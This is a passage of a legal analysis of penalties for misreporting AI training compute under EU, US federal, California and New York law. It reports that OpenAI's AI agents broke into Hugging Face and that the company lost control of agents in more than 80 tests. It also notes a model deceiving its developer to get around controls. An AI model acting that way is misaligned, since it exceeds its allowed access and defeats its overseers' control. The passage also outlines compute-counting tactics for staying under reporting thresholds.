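The Commission seems unable to penalize a model provider for each day it delays producing records, which is a common way to force a company to hand them over. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when it explains how to set the amount, but does not create one. Article 75c, which the July 2026 amendments added, deals with periodic penalties for certain AI systems, such as a chatbot whose maker also built the underlying model, but does not extend to model providers as such. A provider that withholds its training logs therefore risks a fine, but its liability doesn't grow by a set amount each day.

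### Procedure and time limits

The implementing regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The Commission may request information and evaluate a model before it formally opens a case. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The provider can see the documents the findings rely on, except for some confidential material that only outside lawyers and experts may see. A provider can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

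In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, even before it opens proceedings. It needs initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A missing notice could provide the evidence of a breach but wouldn't show that serious damage was likely, so the Commission would also need evidence about what the model can do.

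A provider that misleads the Commission into closing a case may still face it again. The regulation lets the Commission reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, though this power is limited, mainly by time.

The Commission has five years from the day of the breach to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue, starts a new five-year period, up to a total of ten years. Time spent in proceedings before the Court of Justice doesn't count.

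Suppose a provider gives the AI Office a false figure on 1 October 2026. If the Commission does nothing, its power to fine the provider for that answer ends in October 2031. If it requests the training logs in June 2030, it has until June 2035. Further requests could extend the limitation period to October 2036 at the latest. The request probably has to concern the suspected breach, since the regulation refers to steps taken "in respect of" the conduct. A request about copyright, for example, would probably not restart the limitation period for a false compute figure.

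For a continuing breach, the five-year limitation period begins only when the breach ends. A provider that has never filed a required notice is arguably still in breach, so waiting doesn't help it. This also limits the value of a successful lie, because the Commission could still fine the provider for the missing notice that the lie concealed, even after the limitation period for the lie itself has expired.

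### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's first formal requests, of 24 August 2026, were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. In EU merger cases, the Commission can fine a company for a false answer to a simple request, but it must issue a binding decision before it can fine the company for not answering.

Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a similar process under the AI Act, in which a company that ignores one request receives another and risks a fine if it ignores that too. A provider that replied to the August request with a false figure could therefore face a fine sooner than one that didn't reply. Article 101 doesn't distinguish between the two cases, so any difference in timing would come from Commission practice.

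The public accounts of these requests don't mention training compute. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the questions to developers of the most advanced models covered security against theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. According to Cornelißen, the requests went mainly to companies that weren't already in informal contact with the AI Office.

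The questions may still have touched on compute indirectly. Mätzler writes that the AI Office expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk, which for most providers means estimating compute. But a provider that had used a low estimate to hide its model's status may have received only the general questions, not the additional ones for models with systemic risk.

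The Commission has since stepped up its demands, mostly because of incidents with AI agents. On 1 September Virkkunen said the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply (Boursorama, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026). In November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). None of these accounts reports a fine, but four months would have been very quick for one, given the steps the Commission has to follow.

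Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use, and the Commission to follow up its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. The Commission has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the size of the unit that evaluates models. Companies that build on others' models can file complaints, but the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) covers breaches of Articles 53 to 55, not a missing notice under Article 52.

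### Fines for false merger information

The Commission's merger cases offer the closest guide to how it might punish a false compute figure. *The EU AI Act*, by the law firm Orrick, also looks to competition law for lessons. Companies must notify the Commission of large mergers, and the Commission relies heavily on the information they provide because it has only weeks or months to decide whether to allow a deal. It can fine a company up to 1% of turnover for false or misleading information, and up to 10% for completing a deal without the required notice or approval. The maximum fine for hiding a merger is therefore ten times the maximum for lying about it, whereas the AI Act sets the same maximum for failing to notify and for giving false information.

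When Facebook was buying WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission that it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. Two years later, WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers with their Facebook profiles. The Commission found that the matching was already technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff knew this at the time. In 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million for two breaches, one in the merger notification and one in a reply to a request for information.

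In January 2017 General Electric was seeking the Commission's approval to buy LM Wind Power, a maker of turbine blades. It told the Commission that it was not developing a more powerful offshore wind turbine than its existing one. The Commission learned from a third party that General Electric was already offering customers a much larger turbine. The company withdrew its notification and submitted a corrected one within weeks, but the Commission still fined it €52 million in 2019.

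The chemicals company Sigma-Aldrich failed to disclose a research project during its 2015 takeover by the German company Merck. The project was closely linked to a part of Sigma-Aldrich's business that Merck had agreed to sell to preserve competition. The Commission fined Sigma-Aldrich €7.5 million in 2021 for three breaches.

The ceilings in this table are rough. Each is the 1% limit on the company's annual revenue, multiplied by the number of breaches. Sigma-Aldrich's revenue is from its last full year as an independent company.

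| Company | Fine | Rough ceiling | Fine as share of ceiling | Value of the deal | Fine as share of deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook (2017) | €110 million | €500 million | 22% | €14 billion | 0.8% |
| General Electric (2019) | €52 million | €1 billion | 5% | €1.5 billion | 3.5% |
| Sigma-Aldrich (2021) | €7.5 million | €63 million | 12% | €13 billion | 0.06% |

All three merger fines were far below the maximum. At the same shares of the maximum, a provider with a turnover of €10 billion would pay between €15 million and €66 million for one false compute figure, out of a possible €300 million. Three cases are too few to predict fines reliably, and the Commission might go higher under the AI Act. The merger fines punished only the false information, but a provider that concealed its compute might also have ignored its safety duties for years, which would make the breach more serious.

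The fines were also small compared with the deals. Facebook's fine was less than 1% of the price it had agreed to pay for WhatsApp. The price of a deal does not measure the gain from lying about it, though, and the Commission said that Facebook's false statements had not changed its decision to approve the purchase. The Commission could have revoked an approval based on incorrect information, but it left all three approvals in place. Under the AI Act, a provider that hides its model loses the legal benefit of doing so more readily, because its duties apply retroactively.

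The Commission counted Facebook's false notification and false reply as two breaches, which supports the view that a provider could face more than one fine ceiling under Article 101. It also gave Facebook credit for acknowledging the breaches and cooperating, so a provider that admits underreporting could reasonably hope for similar treatment.

The Commission took just over two years to fine General Electric after the false statement, almost three to fine Facebook and nearly six to fine Sigma-Aldrich. Under the AI Act's rules, the Commission could impose a fine after six years only if it had taken an investigative step in the meantime or the breach had continued. The Commission caught Facebook after WhatsApp's own announcement, and General Electric because the company was offering the turbine to customers. But an AI provider can sell access to a model for years without telling customers anything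 about its training compute.

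## Penalties under the Defense Production Act and other US federal law

As of December 2026, US federal law imposes no general duty to report training compute, so a developer can lawfully withhold the figure from the federal government. But knowingly giving a federal agency a false figure may be a crime, for which the people responsible can be imprisoned for up to five years. The EU AI Act provides only for fines on providers, though these can be far larger than US federal fines.

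### How a defense statute came to cover training compute

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to help the president direct industry toward military needs. Section 705 lets the president collect information from companies to administer the Act, including to study whether US industry can support national defense. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock 2024, Institute for Law & AI) reports that presidents have mainly used this power for one-off surveys of particular industries. The Commerce Department assessed the AI industry in 1994.

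Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act to collect information on an ongoing basis about "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Commerce started with a survey in January 2024 and proposed quarterly reporting that September. It argued in the Federal Register that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software already used AI models, so the government needed to know who was building the most powerful models and how safe and secure those models were.

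The proposal would have required companies to identify any training run above 10^26 operations in a quarterly notice, but it didn't expressly require them to report the run's exact size. Commerce would then have sent questions about training, security, ownership of the model and safety tests. The list of topics was open-ended, so Commerce could also have asked for the compute total.

Commerce specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counted as two operations, even though chips often perform them as a single step. A company that counted them as one would have recorded 6 × 10^25 operations for a run of 1.2 × 10^26 and not filed a report. Commerce was less clear about whether separate stages of training counted as one run. A developer that used 7 × 10^25 operations for its main run and 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning could have argued that these were two runs, each below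 the threshold.

Companies would have had 14 days to complete an incomplete filing and seven days to answer requests for clarification. The proposal set no penalties, so Commerce would have relied on those already in the Act and in general criminal law.

### What remains of the reporting duty

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Commerce never finalized its proposal. Bullock had expected the department to adopt an amended version soon, unless a new administration scrapped it. No general federal reporting duty has replaced it. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), joined other organizations in asking Senate leaders for binding standards, because AI companies' recent transparency commitments were "ultimately only voluntary".

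The government still has the power to survey companies. Commerce sent the January 2024 survey before it had proposed any rule specific to AI, so it could probably send another without such a rule. Officials would first have to define the survey's scope and purpose and establish that no federal agency already had adequate data. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the form would also need a valid control number from the White House budget office, or the government couldn't penalize a company for failing to respond.

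The revocation probably doesn't protect a company that lied in the 2024 survey. Section 706 of the Defense Production Act allows prosecution for offenses committed before a rule or order under the Act ended. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so they could charge a company until early 2029 for a false answer it gave in early 2024.

### Fines, prison and court orders under the Act

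The text of both sections appears in the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. Section 705(c) makes it a crime to willfully violate the section or a rule issued under it, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Congress raised the maximum fine from $1,000 in 1992. Willfulness generally requires knowing that the conduct is unlawful, so an honest miscount is not a crime.

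Section 705(c) clearly applies to a company that deliberately withholds a required report. It doesn't mention false reports, but a prosecutor could argue that a company that lies about its training runs has not fulfilled its duty to report them.

The Act also protects companies that answer truthfully. An official who willfully discloses a company's confidential information without authorization faces the same maximum penalty, which gives developers some assurance that competitors won't see their answers.

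A company that refuses to hand over its training logs could end up paying much more than $10,000. The government can subpoena the logs and, if the company refuses, ask a federal court to order the company to produce them. A company that disobeys the order is in contempt, and the judge can impose fines that grow each day until it complies. The European Commission seems to lack this power.

Section 706 lets the president ask a court to stop a violation or order a company to comply, without having to prove that the violation was willful. Under the section, the court "shall" grant such an order, but the Supreme Court held in *Hecht Co. v. Bowles* (1944) that nearly identical wording in a wartime price-control law left judges free to refuse. In that case, a department store had made pricing mistakes in good faith and corrected them.

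An order under section 706 could force a developer to correct its compute figure, but it wouldn't punish the developer for the original false report. Bullock writes that Commerce's rule would have carried "potential civil and criminal penalties", but sections 705 and 706 provide no civil fine. To fine a company for misreporting under the Act, the government would have to prove a crime beyond a reasonable doubt.

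### How general criminal law raises the maximum

The maximum fine is higher than the $10,000 stated in section 705. For federal crimes with a maximum prison term of one year, 18 U.S.C. 3571 allows fines of up to $100,000 for an individual and $200,000 for an organization. These limits replace a lower one in another statute unless that statute specifically exempts itself, and section 705 doesn't.

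Reporting a false figure can also violate 18 U.S.C. 1001, which makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The maximum prison term is normally five years, and the fine is subject to the higher limits for felonies.

| Offense | Maximum prison term | Maximum fine for an individual | Maximum fine for a company |
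|---|---|---|---|
| Willful violation of section 705, by its own terms | 1 year | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| The same violation, with section 3571 applied | 1 year | $100,000, or twice the gain or loss | $200,000, or twice the gain or loss |
| False statement under section 1001 | 5 years | $250,000, or twice the gain or loss | $500,000, or twice the gain or loss |

Prosecutors can charge separate false statements as separate crimes. If a company had falsely told Commerce in seven consecutive quarters that it had no large training run, the fixed maximum fines under section 1001 would total $3.5 million. That is far below what a large provider could face under the EU AI Act, and fixed fines this small do little to deter a company that expects to save more by lying.

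Section 1001 applies to false statements even when nobody was required to provide the information. In *United States v. Rodgers* (1984), the Supreme Court applied it to a man who had falsely told the FBI that his wife had been kidnapped. Courts generally treat silence as criminal concealment only if there was a legal duty to disclose. Suppose a developer has used 1.4 × 10^26 operations and a Commerce official informally asks for the total. The developer can decline to answer, but if it knowingly answers 8 × 10^25, it risks prosecution.

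A prosecutor would also have to show that the figure was material, meaning that it could have influenced a government decision. This would have been easy under Commerce's proposed rule, because 8 × 10^25 was below the reporting threshold and 1.4 × 10^26 was above it. Without a federal threshold, the prosecutor would have to identify another decision that the figure could have influenced, such as whether to test the model. A defendant could dispute that the figure was material, or argue that it was correct under a different way of counting compute.

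Section 3571 allows a fine of twice the gain, but the size of the gain would often be open to argument. In *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court held that a jury must find the facts that raise a criminal fine above its ordinary maximum. Under Section 3571, judges also may not use the twice-the-gain rule if it would unduly complicate or prolong sentencing.

A company might have gained little by evading Commerce's proposed reporting requirement. Commerce estimated that the covered companies would together spend 5,000 hours a year on reporting. If 15 companies shared this work equally and paid $200 an hour, each would spend about $67,000 a year. A fine of twice that amount would be about $133,000, less than the fixed limit of $200,000. A prosecutor could seek a larger fine by showing that the company had profited from keeping its plans secret, but that profit would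 be hard to estimate.

### Can the Act be used for AI reporting?

The main criticism of Executive Order 14110 was that it stretched the Defense Production Act beyond defense production. Bullock cites comments by the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, which argued that the Act is for emergencies and that the government shouldn't use it in normal times for purposes not directly related to defense production. President George H.W. Bush had raised a similar concern when he signed a renewal of the Act in 1992, objecting that collecting companies' data under section 705 in peacetime would intrude on their owners and workers.

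Bullock considers the objection a reasonable policy argument but a weak legal one. Section 705 lets the president collect whatever information is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act, and the Act does not limit surveys to a single occasion. Congress has also expanded the definition of national defense to include energy production, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties have used the Act for purposes not directly related to weapons production, such as supplying California with natural gas during its 2000–2001 energy crisis.

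Some critics object to that history. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that administrations of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy. Past use doesn't prove that a new use is lawful, but Grabow's criticism, which mainly concerns subsidies, doesn't show that Commerce exceeded the text of section 705.

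Bullock's legal argument is persuasive for a count of large training runs, because that count measures industrial capacity. It is weaker for ongoing reports on safety tests, because the government may collect information only to administer the Act. Commerce argued that these tests showed whether the defense industry could rely on the models and whether adversaries might misuse them. A court could accept this, but since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. They still respect discretion that Congress has clearly granted, so the words "in his discretion" are important.

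The proposal lapsed before any court had to decide. Bullock thought only a company covered by the rule could probably sue, and the leading developers that commented didn't oppose mandatory reporting in principle. Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of quarterly. OpenAI wanted Commerce to collect only standardized information relevant to national security.

A developer that lied could have been guilty under section 1001 even if a court had found the reporting rule unlawful. The Supreme Court held in *Bryson v. United States* (1969) that a person who gives the government a false answer cannot defend it by arguing that the government had no right to ask. A developer that doubts a survey's legality can instead challenge it in court.

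### The Act's expiry and the reform bill

The Act's information powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, but Congress appears to have extended them to 11 December. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that a stopgap funding law took effect on 2 September. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), an August draft of that law's provisions on expiring laws, would extend the Act to 11 December. The Congressional Record's *Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027* lists a division with the same title in the version that reached the House. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) also announced new spending under the Act on 8 October.

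With days left, Congress hasn't agreed on a further extension. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) describes another stopgap bill as the most likely way to keep the government funded. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported that on 3 December Senate leaders were preparing to combine a stopgap with the annual defense bill and other measures. Congress could include an extension of the Act in that package. The Act has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025.

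A lapse would make it unclear whether the government could still request compute figures. Under section 705, that power continues for two years after the Act ceases to be in effect, but section 705 is itself one of the provisions that expire, so a company could argue that the two-year extension expires too. Section 1001 has no expiry date, so false statements would remain a crime either way.

The House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 7688, would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but the Senate had no matching bill by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

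H.R. 7688 would raise the maximum fine in section 705 from $10,000 to $100,000. This would have little practical effect, because section 3571 already allows fines of up to $100,000 for an individual and $200,000 for a company. The maximum prison term would stay at one year.

The bill's changes to the power to collect information matter more. It would delete "or appropriate, in his discretion", so the president could collect only information necessary to administer the Act. Information for industry studies would have to be "essential". Commerce could still argue that it needed compute figures to assess the industry, but Bullock's defense of the 2024 proposal could no longer rely on some of the statutory wording that best supports it. The bill would also prohibit the collection of sensitive personal information, which shouldn't affect compute totals. Civil challenges would go to a single court,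 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

### A proposed daily penalty

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, a bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on 24 September 2026, could make federal penalties much larger. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), the bill would create an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards, and companies that didn't comply could face civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

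Mills doesn't mention false reports or training compute. If the bill treated an uncorrected compute figure as a continuing violation, a company could owe up to $91 million after a year. The government also generally needs less proof for a civil penalty than for a criminal conviction. As of early October, the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote on the bill.

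## Penalties under state law in California and New York

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. From 1 January 2027, New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and up to $3 million for later ones. Neither statute requires developers to report their training compute, so a developer that misstates it usually breaks the law only if the false figure leads it to skip required documents.

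### Who pays under SB 53

The penalty section of SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, applies to a large frontier developer that does any of the following:

- fails to publish or transmit a required document, or produces one that doesn't comply;
- makes a false or misleading statement of a kind the law prohibits;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to follow its own safety framework.

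The amount of a penalty under SB 53 depends on the severity of the violation, but the law gives courts no further guidance on setting it. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Because they are civil, the state generally has to show only that a violation more likely than not occurred.

A developer with annual revenue of $500 million or less faces no civil penalty under SB 53, even if it trains a model far above the compute threshold and ignores the duties that apply to every frontier developer.

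A company could plausibly be in this position. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at half its peak speed, 10^26 operations cost about $112 million, which a start-up could pay with investors' money before it had any customers. The revenue test includes affiliates, so it would cover a small laboratory owned by a large company, but it might not cover a start-up in which a large company holds only a minority stake. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer whose revenue rose from $300 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would stay outside the penalty section until January 2028.

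The state could still try to penalize a smaller developer under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices. Courts can treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice, and the penalty is up to $2,500 per violation. The developer could argue that legislators deliberately spared smaller companies, but SB 53 leaves remedies under existing law intact. In *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone Co.* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that another statute blocks an unfair competition claim only if it bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct, and SB 53 seems to do neither.

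### How a false figure becomes a violation

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains its first model above the threshold, using 1.4 × 10^26 operations but recording 9 × 10^25. It releases the model in February 2027 and two substantially modified versions later that year. Because it acts as though SB 53 does not apply to it, it publishes neither a safety framework nor any of the three transparency reports. If the state can prove the true total, it can seek a penalty for the missing documents.

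The company also sends nothing to California's Office of Emergency Services, which normally receives summaries every three months of large developers' assessments of the risks from using their own models internally. This is less clearly a violation, because SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of these risks, and a company that never assessed them could argue that it had nothing to summarize. The state could reply that the company should have had a framework providing for such assessments. That would make the lack of a framework look worse, but it wouldn't clearly make the missing summaries separate violations.

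A developer that already has an acknowledged frontier model gains less by hiding a second one. Its existing framework must cover all its frontier models, so a false compute figure mainly lets it avoid the transparency reports and risk assessments for the hidden model. It also takes on a new risk, because SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about compliance with a framework, and a declaration that it follows its framework for every frontier model would be false.

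A developer can break the law more directly by using a false compute figure to support a claim about safety, such as an announcement that its model used too little compute to pose a catastrophic risk. The false figure could make that statement materially misleading, although SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. Transparency reports don't have to include a compute total, so adding a false one probably wouldn't make a report noncompliant.

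A developer may also face penalties if misreporting compute violates its own framework. SB 53 lets large developers choose the criteria that trigger a new assessment, and one might promise to reassess its models whenever training compute has grown fourfold. If it then understated the compute of its next model to avoid the assessment, it would have failed to follow its framework. The state could penalize that failure even if the developer acknowledged that both models were above the legal threshold.

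### What counts as one violation

SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation but doesn't define a violation for that purpose. A court could treat the company's whole concealment as one failure, or count each missing document separately. The second approach fits the text better, since the penalty section refers to failing to publish "a compliant document". Under that approach, the framework and the three transparency reports would be four violations, with a combined maximum of $4 million. If the four quarterly summaries were also due, the maximum would be $8 million. The penalty section doesn't provide for a new violation each day.

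A dispute over OpenAI's safety framework raises the same question. In the framework, published in May 2026, OpenAI promised to assign each new model a risk tier in each of four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, argues that OpenAI then released three models without assigning any tiers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it complied with SB 53. If the Midas Project is right, a court could count three violations, one for each release, with a maximum penalty of $3 million, or twelve, one for each missing tier, with a maximum of $12 million.

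California may also have only one year to sue for a penalty. SB 53 sets no time limit for penalty actions, and section 340 of the state's Code of Civil Procedure generally sets a one-year limit for suits over statutory penalties owed to the state. If that limit applies, a developer that hid its compute for 18 months might avoid a penalty for the first missing transparency report. The state could argue that the violation continued for as long as the report was missing, or that the year began only when it discovered the concealment. Claims under the Unfair Competition Law have a four-year limit.

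### New York's penalties and daily charge

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, copies much of SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports as identical. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, which would normally include an online model with customers there. Universities doing academic research are exempt.

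New York's attorney general can seek penalties for much the same failures as in California, and again only from large frontier developers. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California. A developer that hid a model's compute and then didn't report a serious incident involving that model would therefore be in breach sooner in New York.

New York also requires a filing that California does not. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. It must also pay a share of the program's running costs. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed, so anyone could see if a well-known developer was missing. Competitors would also have a reason to complain, because they would probably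 be paying part of the missing developer's share.

If a developer doesn't file, the office can, after notice and a hearing, charge it $1,000 a day plus the contributions it owes. At that rate, the charge reaches $365,000 in a year and $1 million in almost three years. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the office can also impose the daily charge for failing to correct false information. This currently has little bearing on compute because the disclosure statement doesn't cover it.

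The same alert lists a missing disclosure statement among the failures for which the attorney general can seek the larger penalties. For the company with $2 billion in revenue, New York's count is therefore one document higher than California's. The table gives the highest penalties the two attorneys general could seek after one year, excluding New York's daily charge.

| Way of counting | California | New York |
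|---|---|---|
| The whole concealment is one violation | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each missing document is a violation, and no quarterly summaries were due | $4 million | $13 million |
| Each missing document is a violation, including four quarterly summaries | $8 million | $25 million |

The New York figures assume that every missing document after the first counts as a later violation, which carries a maximum penalty of $3 million. A court might instead reserve that higher maximum for a developer that offends again after a court has found a first violation. The New York maximums in the last two rows would then be $5 million and $9 million.

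SB 53's duties add to those under other laws, so a penalty in New York would not prevent California from seeking its own. The Illinois law takes effect on the same day as New York's, so a developer that hid a model could be in breach in all three states at once. But the combined maximum of $33 million for California and New York applies only if both states count violations in the way least favorable to the company. If each state found one violation, the company would pay at most $2 million, or 0.1% of its annual revenue.

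### Could New York require compute figures?

New York's office can make rules that add "reporting or publication requirements to facilitate safety and transparency". It could probably use this power to ask large frontier developers for their compute totals, since those totals determine which models the Act covers. The most useful rule would require a figure for every large model a developer trains, including those it considers below the threshold. This would prevent a developer that acknowledges one frontier model from hiding a second by not reporting its compute.

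A rule would be harder to apply to a company that claims to have no frontier model. The Act's reporting duties fall on frontier developers, so the company could argue that the office was regulating businesses the legislature had left out. New York's highest court accepted a similar objection in *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), when it struck down indoor smoking restrictions because a public health agency had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. The office could answer that it can't enforce the threshold without figures from companies near it. That argument seems reasonable, but the outcome would be uncertain.

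With such a rule in place, a developer that lied would face more serious consequences than one that lies now. It would be giving a state office a specific false number, and the office could order a correction and charge $1,000 a day until the developer made it. In New York, filing a document with a public office while knowing that it contains false information and intending to defraud the state is also a felony, punishable by up to four years in prison. A prosecutor would still have to prove intent to defraud, and a dispute over how to count compute would make that harder.

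California's SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services make rules about using federal incident-reporting standards, but it gives no agency a general power to add reporting duties. The legislature would therefore have to pass a new law to require compute figures.

### How the maximums fell

An earlier version of SB 53 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for the most serious violations, ten times the final maximum. In the act's findings, the legislature doesn't explain the reduction. It does express concern about burdening smaller companies, but that is a weak reason to lower a penalty that applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

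SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, took a very different approach. It would have capped the penalty for certain harmful violations at 10% of the market cost of the compute used to train the model, and at 30% for later violations. For a run that cost $112 million, those caps would have been about $11 million and $34 million. The caps would have risen automatically as training runs grew. But a developer that understated its compute by half and wasn't caught would also have halved its maximum penalty for any other violation.

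New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that the legislature amend it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amendment cut the maximums to $1 million and $3 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul objected in her signing memorandum that the bill would impose broad duties on developers "without adequate specificity". According to the article, the amendment addressed her concerns by aligning the law with California's.

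Hochul's objection is a good reason to write clearer duties, but not an obvious reason to cut the penalty for breaking them. Matching California simplifies compliance for companies that operate in both states, but that argument is also stronger for duties than for penalties, because a developer can follow the same procedures in both states whether a violation costs $1 million or $10 million.

Two other changes affect compute misreporting at least as much as the lower maximum penalties. One concerns the ban on false statements. According to an article in the National Law Review, the original Act prohibited developers from knowingly making false statements or misleading omissions in any document produced under it, which would have covered a false compute figure in a required document. The amended Act's list of violations instead ties false statements to the safety framework. So if the office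 adds compute to its forms, the attorney general may not be able to use the ban against a developer that lies on them.

The other change makes evasion harder. Morrison Foerster notes that the original definition of a large developer depended on compute, while the amended one uses revenue. A company can no longer escape the heavier duties by understating its compute spending, and auditors and tax authorities also examine its revenue. But the Act still applies only to frontier developers, so a company can still fall outside it by understating the number of operations in its training runs.

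### Enforcement so far

California doesn't appear to have sought any penalty under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. In the state's largest case against an AI developer so far, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July attack in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, not SB 53. The state could still argue that a breach of SB 53 was an unlawful business practice, but the penalty would then be the one in the Unfair Competition Law.

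SB 53's incident rules also fit the attack poorly. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without any injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The complaint's allegation that OpenAI didn't follow its own internal policies is closer to a breach of SB 53's framework duty, although a company can have policies that are not part of its framework.

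California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two OpenAI entities, along with restitution and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

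Small penalties can add up when a court counts each statement to the public separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 200,000 communications. The state had sued under the Unfair Competition Law and a similar law on false advertising. If a developer advertised a false compute figure to customers as evidence that its model was safe, the state might be able to seek more under these laws than under SB 53. If the developer only kept the figure in its own files, there would be no public statements to count.

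OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that California's suit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Other plaintiffs have sued AI companies under general consumer and competition law, in cases that don't center on training compute. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that eight states filed coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026 under their laws on unfair and deceptive practices, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing safety tests. In November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for a court order, not civil penalties,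 which private plaintiffs can't obtain under that law.

California's investigation of OpenAI also suggests that a compute case could be hard to prove. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena at the end of September. By mid-November, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI had produced mostly public information, its own blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The state already knew that the Hugging Face attack had happened, but to prove that a developer understated its compute, it would need internal training logs, which SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep.

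## Safe harbors for good-faith estimates

A developer that honestly misjudges its training compute commits no federal crime in the United States, and the European Commission can fine it only if it was careless. California and New York excuse false statements made honestly and reasonably. But a miscount is more likely to lead a developer to not publish a required document, and neither state expressly excuses that failure, even if it was honest. The Commission accepts estimates that are up to 30% off, but this safe harbor doesn't exempt a model whose true total is above the threshold.

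### Four standards of fault

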